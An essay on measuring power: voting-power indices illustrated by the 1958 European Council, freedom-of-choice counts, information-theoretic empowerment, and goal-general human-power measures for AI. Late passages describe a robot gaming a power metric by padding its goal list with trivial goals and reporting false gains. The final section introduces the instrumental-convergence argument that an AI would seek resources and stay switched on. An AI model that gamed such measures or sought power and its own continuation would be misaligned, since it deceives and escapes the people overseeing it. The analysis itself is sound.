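An index of resources predicts the outcome of a conflict best when both sides want roughly the same thing and are willing to spend nearly everything on it. In the Second World War, the great powers turned most of their steel, fuel and labour into weapons and armies, and the Allies had far more of all of these. An observer could expect the Allies to win a long war without knowing much about each government's aims. An index can also show limits on what a state can do, since a country with a tiny economy cannot maintain a fleet of aircraft carriers whatever its government wants. And because money and soldiers help with many purposes, a state with more of both will probably get its way more often across many disputes, even if the index predicts any single dispute poorly.

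Measuring power by resources works less well when the sides care unequally about the outcome, when distance or terrain matters, or when the stronger state wants something that its resources cannot produce. Better weights would help in comparing China and the United States in 2012, since each led in something. In the Vietnam War, however, the United States had more than North Vietnam of all six things that CINC counts, so no choice of weights would have put North Vietnam ahead.

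## Measuring the power of voters

A committee that votes has a rule for which combinations of votes pass a proposal. Anyone who knows the rule can list those combinations and see what difference each member makes, without knowing what any of them wants. War has no such rule about how many soldiers make a victory, so counting soldiers and factories cannot show who will win. Because the calculation for voting is exact, one can also find the point at which the members' goals have to be considered.

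### Swings

A voter has a *swing* when her vote decides the result, given how the others have voted. A voter who never has a swing is a *dummy*, named after the bridge player who lays down his cards and watches the others play.

The psychiatrist and mathematician Lionel Penrose based a measure of power on swings in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. If there are n voters, the other n − 1 can vote yes or no in 2ⁿ⁻¹ different ways. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure is the fraction of these in which the voter has a swing:

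power = number of swings ÷ 2ⁿ⁻¹

If all these ways are equally likely, the fraction is also the chance that a proposal passes when she votes yes, minus the chance that it passes when she votes no. This is Dahl's formula for power, with the committee in place of the person who responds. To compare voters, researchers often normalise the measure by dividing each voter's swings by the total for all voters, so that the shares add up to 1.

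### Luxembourg in the Council of 1958

The European Economic Community, the predecessor of the European Union, began in 1958 with six members. In its Council of Ministers, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A qualified majority required 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg seemed to have done well, since it had a quarter of Germany's votes but only about a two-hundredth of its population (Życzkowski and Słomczyński, *Voting in the European Union*, 2004).

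But Luxembourg could have a swing only if the other five governments cast exactly 11 votes in favour. Their weights were all even, so their votes could never total 11, and Luxembourg was a dummy. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025), Steven Brams and Paul Affuso were probably the first academics to show this, in 1976, after the Community had changed the weights.

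Belgium has a swing when the others cast 10 or 11 votes in favour. This happens when the Netherlands and exactly two of the three large states vote yes. There are three pairs of large states, and Luxembourg can vote either way, which gives Belgium 3 × 2 = 6 swings. The Netherlands has 6 for the same reason.

Germany has a swing when the others cast between 8 and 11 votes in favour. Leaving Luxembourg aside, this happens in five ways:

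- France and Italy vote yes, and Belgium and the Netherlands vote no (8 votes).
- France and Italy vote yes with one of the two smaller states (10 votes, two ways).
- One of France and Italy votes yes with both of the smaller states (8 votes, two ways).

Luxembourg can again vote either way, so Germany has 5 × 2 = 10 swings, as do France and Italy. The total for all six members is 42.

| Member | Votes | Share of votes | Swings (out of 32) | Share of swings |
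|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 4 each | 23.5% each | 10 each | 23.8% each |
| Belgium, Netherlands | 2 each | 11.8% each | 6 each | 14.3% each |
| Luxembourg | 1 | 5.9% | 0 | 0% |

If every combination of votes was equally likely, Luxembourg would still have been on the winning side half the time, which in Barry's terms is luck. Germany would have been on the winning side in 21 cases out of 32, and Barry called the difference between that and one half "decisiveness". In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2000) note the irony that Barry dismissed Banzhaf's index as a gimmick without seeing that his own measure was the same as Penrose's.

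Luxembourg's position depended on the exact rule. For some decisions about coal and steel, the *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission*, signed in 1965, required 12 votes from at least four members. Under this rule, the three large states could not pass a measure on their own. Luxembourg therefore had one swing, which occurred when the three large states voted yes and Belgium and the Netherlands voted no. After Britain, Ireland and Denmark joined in 1973, Luxembourg had two votes.

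The game theorists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed the main rival to this index in 1954. In their model, members join a coalition one at a time, in random order, until it has enough votes to win. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all possible orders in which that member brings the coalition up to the quota. For the 1958 Council, the index is 23.3 per cent for each large state, 15 per cent each for Belgium and the Netherlands, and zero for Luxembourg.

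### Where preferences enter the calculation

A swing is defined without reference to goals, but adding up swings gives each of the 32 combinations the same weight. As Życzkowski and Słomczyński say, this amounts to assuming that every voter is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others. Governments usually vote yes when they prefer a proposal to the existing policy, so this is an assumption about how likely they are to have various preferences.

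Other assumptions give other figures. If France and Germany always agree, and everything else stays the same, Belgium has a swing only when France, Germany and the Netherlands vote yes and Italy votes no. Belgium's chance of having a swing therefore falls from 6/32 to 4/32. Italy's chance rises from 10/32 to 12/32, because the other two large states are now more often on the same side. The order of the states can also change. If France, Germany and the Netherlands voted yes on everything, and Italy and Belgium voted no, the yes side would always have 10 votes, or 11 with Luxembourg. Belgium could then pass any proposal by switching to yes, but a switch by Germany would have no effect because the proposal would fail anyway.

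Luxembourg scores zero under all these assumptions because its vote could never change the outcome. We can therefore show that it was powerless under the 12-vote rule without knowing or guessing what the governments wanted. But to say that Germany had five-thirds as much power as Belgium, we have to assume something about the governments' preferences.

### Garrett and Tsebelis against power indices

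The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis think the usual assumption is badly wrong for the European Union. In *An institutional critique of intergovernmentalism* (1996), they imagine a council of seven governments with one vote each, where a proposal needs five votes to pass. They number the governments from 1, which wants the least European integration, to 7, which wants the most. There are 21 possible groups of five, and a conventional index gives every government a seventh of the power.

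But some of these groups would never form. If governments 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 all prefer a proposal to the existing policy, government 5 will prefer it too, because its position is between those of 4 and 6. Garrett and Tsebelis therefore count only the groups without gaps, which are 12345, 23456 and 34567. Governments 3, 4 and 5 belong to all three, governments 2 and 6 to two, and governments 1 and 7 to one. The three central governments then have 3/15 of the power each, their neighbours 2/15 each, and the two at the ends 1/15 each.

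Felsenthal and Machover object that the governments voting no should have no gaps between them either. The objection is fair and rules out one of the three groups. When governments on a line choose between a proposal and the existing policy, everyone on one side of the midpoint between the two votes yes and everyone on the other side votes no, so governments 2 to 6 could never all vote yes while 1 and 7 both vote no. Dropping that group gives each central government a fifth and each of the others a tenth, which still supports the main point that a government with views near the middle will more often be one that a majority needs.

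Garrett and Tsebelis argue that this matters in practice. From 1995 Britain and Germany each had 10 of the Council's 87 votes, so their power was equal according to an index, even though Britain's attachment to national sovereignty had left it isolated. In their view, governments do not come together at random.

They also argue that it matters who makes the proposal. Suppose that the seven governments' positions are evenly spaced, that existing policy is where government 1 wants it, and that the European Commission wants more integration than any of them. The Commission needs the votes of governments 3 to 7. Government 3 will accept any policy that is closer to its own position than existing policy is. If the Council cannot easily amend the proposal, the Commission can therefore get a policy just short of government 5's position.

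Something similar happened in 1989, when the European Parliament insisted on stricter exhaust standards for small cars than the Council had adopted. A reluctant majority in the Council accepted them because the alternative was no common standard. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) concluded in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* that no index, however sophisticated, could take account of such procedures. Felsenthal and Machover reply that several voting bodies can be combined into a single model. That would show whose agreement a law needs, but not, by itself, the advantage of choosing what the others vote on.

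### Equal probability as a way to represent ignorance

Felsenthal and Machover accept that measuring a government's present power requires taking preferences into account. They defend the index for a different purpose, designing constitutions. Governments and their alliances change, and Britain and Spain may be far apart on fishing but close together on another subject. Fitting voting weights to the preferences of the day would therefore be a mistake, so they want designers to work behind a "veil of ignorance", the philosopher John Rawls's phrase for choosing rules without knowing whom they will favour.

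This is a good reason to leave out the preferences that governments happen to have, but it doesn't show that every government should have an even chance of voting yes. In a second 1999 article, *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, Garrett and Tsebelis objected that treating all "states of the world" as equally likely makes the conclusions depend heavily on how one divides the world into states. For example, a government may vote yes, vote no because a proposal goes too far, or vote no because it doesn't go far enough. If these three cases are equally likely, the chance of a yes vote is 1/3 rather than 1/2. In the 1958 Council, each large state's share of the power then rises from 23.8 to 25 per cent, and Belgium's falls from 14.3 to 12.5 per cent. The count of a politician's possible projects had the same problem, since it also depended on how one divided the outcomes.

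We may also not know how likely voters are to vote yes. The mathematician Philip Straffin showed in 1977 that if all voters have the same chance of voting yes, and that chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a voter's probability of having a swing equals the Shapley–Shubik index. The two best-known indices can therefore represent ignorance of what voters want in two different ways. They give nearly the same values for the 1958 Council, but ignorance alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

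Felsenthal and Machover also proved a result about a measure that uses preferences openly. Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt had proposed a strategic power index in 1999, which Schmidtchen and Steunenberg (2011), in *On the Possibility of a Preference-based Power Index*, later defended. It gives each voter a preferred policy and asks how far from it the actual outcomes are on average:

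strategic power = (D₀ − D) ÷ D₀

Here D is the voter's average distance from the outcome and D₀ is the average distance for a dummy. Felsenthal and Machover showed that if preferences are independent and spread evenly over a perfectly symmetrical set of policies, such as a circle, this index is the Penrose–Banzhaf measure multiplied by a constant. If there are only two possible policies, the constant is 1.

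In the 1958 Council, for example, let the distance be 0 when a government gets the policy it prefers and 1 when it gets the other. The distance is 1 for Germany in 11 cases out of 32, and for Luxembourg, a dummy, in 16. Germany's strategic power is therefore (16 − 11) ÷ 16 = 5/16, equal to its 10 swings out of 32.

Felsenthal and Machover saw this as a vindication of the Penrose–Banzhaf measure, which in their view has nothing to do with payoffs. It is true that no payoff appears in the formula. But their result also shows that the formula gives the same number as an average over all the preferences voters might have, so it works as a goal-general measure. (Some theorems in machine learning also average over randomly drawn goals.)

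The calculation does not require a moral judgement, although people can use its results to support one. Życzkowski and Słomczyński start from the principle that every EU citizen should have equal influence on the Council's decisions. In a country of N people, one person's chance of deciding a national vote is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of N. To compensate, they propose giving each country a voting weight proportional to the square root of its population. A country with 200 times Luxembourg's population would get about 14 times its weight. Someone who thinks that states, rather than citizens, should have equal influence can reject the proposal without disputing the calculation.

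### Can a power index use preferences?

In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), the economists Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued that a measure of someone's power must not refer to that person's own preferences. An earlier version, a chapter of Braham's *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success* (2004), gives the example of Robinson Crusoe, who has a computer on his island and can read *Treasure Island* or watch a Wagner opera. He can't stand Wagner, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is unable to watch the opera. Similarly, salt is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. Braham and Holler think preference-based indices commit the exercise fallacy by treating a swing that a voter would never want to use as if it did not exist.

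Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén, who had developed such an index, replied in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005). They agreed that power is not the same as satisfaction. But they argued that measuring how much power someone has, rather than whether he has any, requires weighing the situations in which he could use it. They thought a situation should get no weight if other people's strategies mean it will never arise.

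They also argued that a person's own preferences affect what others let him do. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, whose oil money could buy more once he had given up his weapons programmes and the United States had changed its policy towards him. This effect is real, but it works through what other people believe. If Gaddafi had convinced the Americans without changing his mind, he would have gained the same options. An analyst could therefore measure those options by asking how the Americans would respond, without counting Gaddafi's own wishes separately. Braham and Holler left open whether other people's preferences belong in a measure of power, so the two sides disagree less on this point than their titles suggest.

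Napel and Widgrén argue more convincingly that it is not always clear when someone is unable to do something. Braham and Holler allow that a phobia can remove an option altogether, while a mere dislike cannot. But there is no clear line between a man who takes the stairs because lifts terrify him and one who takes them because he strongly dislikes lifts. Braham and Holler are still right about ordinary cases. A government that always votes with its allies can still vote against them, and its allies may treat it better because they know this.

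### Influence and a share of the prize

Some of the dispute arises because people use "voting power" to mean two things. Felsenthal and Machover distinguish I-power, a voter's influence over whether a proposal passes, from P-power, the share of a prize that a voter can expect. They think the Penrose–Banzhaf measure suits I-power, while the Shapley–Shubik index is an attempt to measure P-power.

Suppose a federal government needs the support of at least one of two provinces to pass a law. Its vote is decisive unless both provinces vote no, so its Penrose–Banzhaf measure is 3/4. Each province is decisive only when the federal government votes yes and the other province votes no, so each has 1/4. Now suppose whoever passes the law divides a sum of money among themselves. The Shapley–Shubik index gives the federal government two-thirds of the power and each province a sixth. But if the federal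 government can make one province a final offer, that province may accept almost nothing, because otherwise it gets nothing. Felsenthal and Machover concede that no index of this kind of power is generally accepted, because nobody has fully worked out how several people will bargain.

An index of P-power also builds in a goal, since it assumes that every voter wants as large a share of the prize as possible. That assumption is reasonable for money but not for most laws. Stricter exhaust standards, for example, also apply in the countries that voted against them, and the winners have no prize to divide.

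Confusing the two kinds of power can lead to bad arguments. Garrett and Tsebelis noticed that if four Mediterranean governments voted as a bloc in the 15-member Council, their combined share on the normalised index would fall from about 0.32 to 0.25, and asked why they would form one. This would be a good question if the governments were dividing a fixed prize. But Felsenthal and Machover calculated that the bloc would have a swing with probability 0.355, while the four governments' separate probabilities add up to only 0.325, though they warn that such a sum means little because several governments can have a swing at the same time. The bloc's share falls only because other governments gain influence too, which need not matter to a government that wants to get its own policies through.

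Which measure to use therefore depends on what someone wants to find out. A diplomat negotiating Luxembourg's voting weight in 1957 needed to know how often its vote could change the outcome over decades of unknown proposals, and counting swings would have shown that it never could. A car manufacturer deciding whom to lobby in 1989 needed to know which governments were undecided and who could make the next proposal. Party leaders sharing out ministries after an election need a theory of bargaining to work out how many each of them can demand.

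## Counting the outcomes an agent can bring about

A proposal in a committee either passes or fails, so measuring a voter's power only requires finding out how often she can decide the result. Most people can bring about more than two outcomes, and an obvious way to extend the measure without referring to goals is to count those outcomes.

Economists first used such counts to measure freedom of choice rather than power. The two differ. A castaway is free to leave his island in Hillel Steiner's sense, because nobody is stopping him, but he has no power to leave. But comparing two people's freedom raises the same problem as comparing their power when each has options the other lacks.

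### Three axioms that lead to counting

Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for deciding which of two sets of options offers more freedom:

1. **Indifference between no-choice situations.** Any two sets that contain a single option offer the same freedom.
2. **Strict monotonicity.** Two different options offer more freedom than one of them alone.
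3. **Independence.** If an option belongs to neither of two sets, adding it to both does not change how they compare.

Together the axioms imply that freedom depends only on the number of options, though each axiom seems modest on its own. Suppose one person can travel only by train and another only by car. By the first axiom they have equal freedom, and by the third they still do if each also gets a bicycle. Repeating this step with other options shows that any two sets of two options offer equal freedom. By the second axiom, a car and a bus offer more freedom than a car alone. Adding a bicycle to both sets then shows that three options offer more freedom than two, and the same reasoning works for larger sets.

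The problem comes from combining the first axiom with the third. Someone who can only take the train and someone who can only take a blue car can reasonably be called equally unfree, because neither has a choice. But if each also gets a red car, the axioms imply that they are still equally free, although one can now choose between a train and a car and the other only between two colours of car. *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) recounts that Pattanaik and Xu raised this problem themselves, and in 2000 tried to solve it with a measure of how similar options are, defined independently of anyone's preferences.

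*Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster 2010) compares three ways to value a set of options. The first counts the options and uses no preferences. The second uses one preference and treats a set as only as good as its best option, so a red car adds nothing for someone who hates driving. The third uses several preferences at once. The three approaches correspond, in that order, to goal-free, goal-relative and goal-general measures of power.

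### Do the options have to be worth having?

The economist Amartya Sen objected to counting options. He argued that three dreadful options give a person less freedom than three excellent ones, and he thought that nobody could judge the extent of someone's freedom without considering what she values or has reason to value.

This objection is strong against a measure of how well off people are, but weaker against a count of what someone has the power to do. An officer who can choose which of three villages to burn has more power than a gardener who can choose which of three flower beds to plant, though the officer's options are much worse. A plain count wrongly ranks the two as equal because it leaves out how much difference each option makes, mainly to the villagers. As with Lukes's example of the death penalty, an analyst can find that out without judging whether any of the options is good.

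The philosopher Charles Taylor gave a more elaborate counterexample in 1979. Communist Albania had abolished religion, while people in Britain could worship as they liked. But Albania had far fewer traffic lights. Londoners had to stop at traffic lights every day, and many never went to church, so counting the acts each country restricted might show that Albania was freer. Taylor thought this absurd and concluded that we have to judge which freedoms are significant.

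Ian Carter replied in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) that freedom also has a value that does not depend on the value of the particular things people are free to do. People do not know what they will want or discover in future, so they have a reason to want more options without being able to say which. If we weighted every option by its value, calling one country freer than another would mean only that its people could do more valuable things, and the comparison would leave out this reason. Carter therefore proposed measuring in physical terms how much action is open to people, and counting the combinations of acts they could perform rather than single acts.

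Counting combinations makes a ban on religion look much more serious. Someone who has three ways to spend each Sunday instead of two can spend a year of Sundays in 3⁵² ways instead of 2⁵², which is about 1.4 billion times as many. But red lights also remove combinations, because drivers cannot do various other things during each minute they wait. The real Albania is an easy case, because its government also banned private cars and stopped almost everyone from leaving the country. A harder case is an imaginary country exactly like Britain but without churches or traffic lights. Most people would call Britain freer without asking how many traffic lights it had, which suggests that Taylor is right about how people ordinarily compare freedom.

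Carter's point about ignorance is still a good reason to count options when measuring power, but it depends on goals. On this argument, having many options is worthwhile because one of them may serve a goal the person turns out to have. The argument gives no reason to count an option that could serve no goal anyone might have.

### Empowerment

In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that they called empowerment. Researchers have since used it to give simulated agents something to pursue when nobody has set them a task. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a highly empowered agent as one with the potential to have a large effect on the world.

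The measure comes from the theory of communication. A channel, such as a telegraph line, has a capacity, which is the greatest amount of information that people can reliably send through it each time they use it. Klyubin and his colleagues treated the world as a channel through which an agent sends messages to its own future. The agent chooses actions, and someone who looks at the world afterwards tries to work out which actions it chose. If the observer can distinguish many different choices, the agent had a lot of influence. In symbols:

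empowerment = the maximum, over all p(a), of I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the state of the world afterwards, and p(a) is the probability that the agent picks each action. H(S′) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the resulting state, and H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know what the agent did. The difference, I(A; S′), is the *mutual information* between action and result. Its maximum measures how much influence the agent's situation allows, even if the agent does not act in the way that achieves it.

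In a deterministic world, the action determines the next state, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left. H(S′) is greatest when all k reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ k. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of distinguishable futures the agent can bring about. A robot in the middle of a tiled floor that has to try to move one tile north, south, east or west can reach four tiles, so its empowerment over one step is 2 bits. In a corner, two of the four moves run it into a wall and leave it where it is. It can then reach only three tiles, including its own, so its empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

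Taking logarithms preserves order, so in a deterministic world empowerment ranks positions exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's count does. The formula is more useful when chance is involved. If two buttons start the same lottery between two outcomes, the agent has no influence over which one happens, so its empowerment is zero. If each button produces its own outcome nine times out of ten and the other button's outcome otherwise, empowerment is about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if each button always produced its own outcome.

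No goal appears in these formulas, but someone has to decide what counts as a difference between two futures. In Shah and colleagues' version of the formula, a "sensor" selects which parts of the future state count, because an agent need not care about all of it. They report that the choice matters. In earlier simulations by other researchers, agents that tried to keep as many different views as possible within reach moved together in the same direction, like a flock of birds. When 125 simulated agents each tried to maximise their own empowerment, they split into two bands heading in opposite directions. (The two methods also differ in other ways, so the sensors may not explain the whole contrast.)

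### A measure that adds up goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which they regard, citing Lukes, as a key aspect of power. They want an AI system to protect and increase people's power without having to guess what any particular person wants. They therefore propose a measure that considers many goals a person might have:

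power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals g, where a goal is a set of states of the world in which the person would have what she wanted. C(g) is the probability, discounted for delay, that she would attain g if she pursued it, and the exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1. If she can attain any one of k goals for certain, her power is log₂ k, which would also be her empowerment if those were the only outcomes.

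Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. One requires that all goals count equally, and another that adding a goal the person cannot attain makes no difference. The logarithm comes from an axiom that a person's power in two unrelated situations is the sum of her power in each. The exponent exceeds 1 because of a preference for reliability, which means that a person gains power if the probability of attaining one goal rises and that of a less likely goal falls by the same amount. With an exponent of 2, for example, two goals with probabilities of 0.5 each contribute 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the sum, while probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 contribute 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52.

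*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), an earlier version of the work, illustrates this preference by comparing a person's choice between two certain outcomes with her choice between two coin tosses. With an exponent of 2, the certain outcomes give 1² + 1² = 2, so she has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of power. Each coin toss decides between two different outcomes, so there are four in all, and she can get any one of them with probability ½ by picking the right coin. The sum is 4 × (½)² = 1, so her power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because anyone who sees the outcome can tell which option she chose.

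Two situations in which the person can change nothing complete the comparison:

| What the person can do | Outcomes that may occur | Empowerment | Heitzig and Potham's measure (exponent 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two certain outcomes | 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Choose between two coin tosses | 4 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Nothing, and one outcome is certain | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Nothing, and four outcomes are equally likely | 4 | 0 bits | −2 bits |

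With an exponent of 2, someone who can choose between two coin tosses has no more power than someone who can do nothing and whose future is certain. That seems odd, but the ranking depends on the exponent. With 1.5, the person with the coins has half a bit and ranks above the helpless person, while with 3 she has −1 bit and ranks below him. Heitzig and Potham choose 2 mainly for symmetry, since a person facing k outcomes then scores log₂ k if she fully controls which one occurs and −log₂ k if chance determines it. They call the exponent a normative parameter. That seems right in that somebody has to choose it, although an engineer might prefer reliability without holding any particular view about ethics.

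Heitzig and Potham's measure has an advantage over empowerment when people make mistakes. Suppose someone faces a menu on which every item leads to a different outcome, and she is eleven times as likely to pick the item she wants as any other single item. With ten items, she gets what she wants with probability 0.55, and her power is log₂ (10 × 0.55²), or about 1.6 bits. With 100 items, the probability falls to 0.1 and her power to zero, while her empowerment rises to 6.6 bits. An AI system that maximised empowerment would therefore keep lengthening the menu, while one that maximised Heitzig and Potham's measure would stop at ten items.

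Heitzig and Potham also tested their approach in a small simulation. A human stood behind a locked door that only a robot could open, and the robot did not know where the human wanted to go. Heitzig and Potham treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the way. The environment was very simple, but the result shows that an agent can sometimes help a person by increasing a goal-general measure of her power, because an open door lets her reach many different squares.

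Heitzig and Potham rely more plainly on moral judgements when they combine the power of several people. They deliberately give most weight to those with the least power. Under the setting they chose in 2025, taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers her power from 1 bit to 0, and no gain to one other person who already had at least 1 bit can make up for that loss. Someone who rejects this view of fairness can still use the formula for one person's power.

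### Influence that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, published in November 2026, worked out how the two measures are related. They connected them through a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer who watches what happens can learn about which goal the person was pursuing. They proved the following chain:

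floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ influence actually exercised ≤ empowerment

The floor is calculated from Heitzig and Potham's measure and rises with it. It holds because an observer could guess that the person wanted whatever she ended up getting. If she usually attains her goal, this guess is usually right, so events must reveal a good deal about it. The other end of the chain holds because her goal can affect the world only through her actions. What events reveal about the goal cannot exceed the influence of those actions, which cannot exceed the most influence her situation allows. The proof of the floor assumes that no course of events satisfies two goals at once, and that the observer initially considers all the goals equally likely.

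So a person who can reliably attain many different goals must have considerable empowerment. But considerable empowerment doesn't guarantee that ability, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which the gap between the two is very large. A person has three moves and wants to enter one of four rooms. A robot can either let her operate seven switches that don't matter to any of her possible goals but block the way to the rooms, or let her enter the rooms but freeze the switches.

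With the switches, she can flip any one of the seven or wait at each of three moves, so there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences of events, and her empowerment is 9 bits. With the rooms, she can enter any of the four at the first, second or third move, or wait throughout, so there are 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 sequences, and her empowerment is about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would therefore give her the switches, although she could then never enter a room. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, she has 2 bits of power with the rooms, because she can attain any of four goals for certain, and minus infinity with the switches, because she can attain none of them.

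This example uses a version of empowerment that counts whole sequences of events. Counting only final states, as Klyubin and his colleagues originally did, changes the figures but not the ranking. Three moves can leave the board in 64 different positions (6 bits), while the person can end up in one of four rooms or outside them all (about 2.3 bits).

A defender of empowerment could reply that the robot should have used a better sensor, in Shah and colleagues' sense. If the sensor recorded only which room the person was in, her empowerment with the switches would be zero, and the robot would open the rooms. This would solve the problem, but the engineer who chose the sensor would have to know that people care about rooms, not switches. The formula would still contain no goal, because the engineer would have taken goals into account before applying it.

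In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' other example, a person has two possible goals and a button for each. Pressing a button attains its goal nine times out of ten and otherwise leads to the same failed outcome, whichever button she pressed. Someone then swaps the wires, so that each button produces the other goal with the same probability. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits both before and after the swap, because an observer who knows about the wires can still work out what she wanted. But her chance of attaining the goal she wants falls from 0.9 to zero. If the two buttons are her only possible actions, her empowerment does not change either. Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan had noted a similar problem in 2022, that shuffling the keys of an interface does not change how much information passes through it.

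It is less clear that the swap deprives her of power. Once she discovers it, she can press the other button and again succeed nine times out of ten. The calculation gives zero because it assumes that she keeps behaving as before. Whether she is powerless therefore depends on how we treat ignorance, as it does for someone who doesn't know the combination to a safe. Empowerment does not depend on what she knows. Someone who expects her to use the interface tomorrow, without instructions, has good reason to prefer Heitzig and Potham's measure.

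The examples with the switches and the wires are artificial, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in randomly generated situations. They simulated 1,000 environments, each containing 50 situations in which a person chose among eight actions that led to five outcomes with various probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal. The chain held in all 50,000 situations, as the proof requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274.

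The measures mostly agreed about which situations were better. Empowerment and the floor put two situations from the same environment in the same order about 79 per cent of the time. The measures agreed less often about which of the 50 situations was best. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same one in 57.8 per cent of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8 per cent. Picking at random would produce agreement only 2 per cent of the time, so these rates are far above chance, although Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare them to a coin flip. They also point out that the simulation makes agreement more likely, since it contains no useless switches and no crossed wires. It also uses an exponent of 1, which scores a choice between coin tosses as highly as a choice between certain outcomes. The results therefore do not show how closely empowerment would agree with a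 measure that uses the exponent of 2 that Heitzig and Potham recommend.

### How finely to divide outcomes

All these measures depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose Anna can take a job in Paris or Rome, and Ben can take one in Paris, Rome or Madrid. Ben has three outcomes to Anna's two, or 1.58 bits to her 1. But Anna's employer also lets her choose between a black pen and a blue one, while Ben's gives everyone a black one. If we count pen colour as part of the outcome, Anna has four outcomes, or 2 bits, Ben still has 1.58 bits, and the order is reversed. (The same thing happened to the politicians' two offices when a bridge, a road and a harbour were treated as one transport link.) Anyone can reverse an order this way by listing enough trivial things that one person controls and the other does not.

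Details that nobody controls cause a different problem. Suppose the chance of rain on Anna's first day is one half in either city. If we include the weather, there are four outcomes, such as Paris with rain and Rome without it, and she can attain any one of them with probability one half. Her empowerment is still 1 bit, because she has no influence over the rain. But if each of the four outcomes is a separate goal, Heitzig and Potham's measure with an exponent of 2 falls from 1 bit to zero, by the same calculation as for the two coin tosses. Anna's choice between two certain outcomes has become a choice between two gambles, although only our description of her situation has changed.

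Heitzig and Potham can avoid this by keeping the goals broad. If the only goals are to work in Paris and to work in Rome, each goal is a set of states that includes both kinds of weather, and Anna has 1 bit of power however detailed the description is. In the 2025 version, they chose not to treat each single final state as a goal for a related reason, because such a list would not work well when someone refined the model of the world. But to keep the goals broad, somebody must decide that Anna might care about which city she works in and not about having a dry first day in Paris.

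Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that specifying a list of goals can distort the measure, because some goals are much broader or come in many more variants than others. They also warn that people could manipulate the list. In 2026 they suggested deriving it from the model of the world, in the simplest case by treating every possible state as a goal. Nobody can then add goals separately, but whoever builds the model still decides how many states it has. Deriving the list this way also brings back the difficulty about refinement that they had pointed out a year earlier. They themselves note that the model's level of detail could lead to "wishful thinking".

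Pattanaik and Xu's use of similarity has a comparable problem. A red car and a blue car are similar as means of transport, but not to a driver whom the police expect to find in a red car. One can define a scale of similarity without mentioning anyone's preferences, for example by measuring differences in weight, speed and colour. But deciding how much colour should count requires some idea of what people use cars for. Carter avoids this decision by using physical units, which count all movements of matter alike, but they therefore give weight to differences that hardly anyone cares about. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues observe, people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust is.

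A more promising approach is to find out what goals people have. Heitzig and Potham suggest that engineers could derive the list from the representations of common human goals inside large language models, which would mostly require statistical data about people in general rather than information about any one person. The choice of goals would then rest on facts that others could check, as it would if it came from a survey. Those facts would not fully determine the list, because a survey that asked about "a good job" would produce a shorter list than one that asked separately about pay, hours and colleagues.

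Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that a different family of goals gives different numbers, and that they did not consider goals outside the family they used. They also warn that a robot told to maximise people's power could exploit the choice of goals. For instance, if it could influence the list, it might add hundreds of goals that are easy to attain, such as sitting in one chair rather than another, and then report that everyone had become more powerful.

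Equal weights make this easier, because splitting a goal into ten versions gives it up to ten times as much weight. One could instead give each goal a probability, and divide that probability among the versions whenever someone splits the goal. Heitzig and Potham consider using probabilities for another reason, which is that a robot could update them as it learned what a person wanted. A robot that learned nothing would keep giving weight to many goals she might have. As a robot became more certain about her goals, it would give more weight to those she actually had, and the measure would gradually change from goal-general to goal-relative.

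## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

A robot that doesn't know what a person wants can still help her by opening a door, because an open door serves many goals. Several writers on AI apply the same reasoning to the robot's own goals. If money, energy and staying switched on would help with nearly any task, a robot has a reason to want them whatever its final goal is. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some instrumental goals help achieve a wide range of final goals. If power is one of these instrumental goals, people can predict something about how an agent will treat power while knowing almost nothing about what it wants power for.

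### All-purpose means in Hobbes and Rawls

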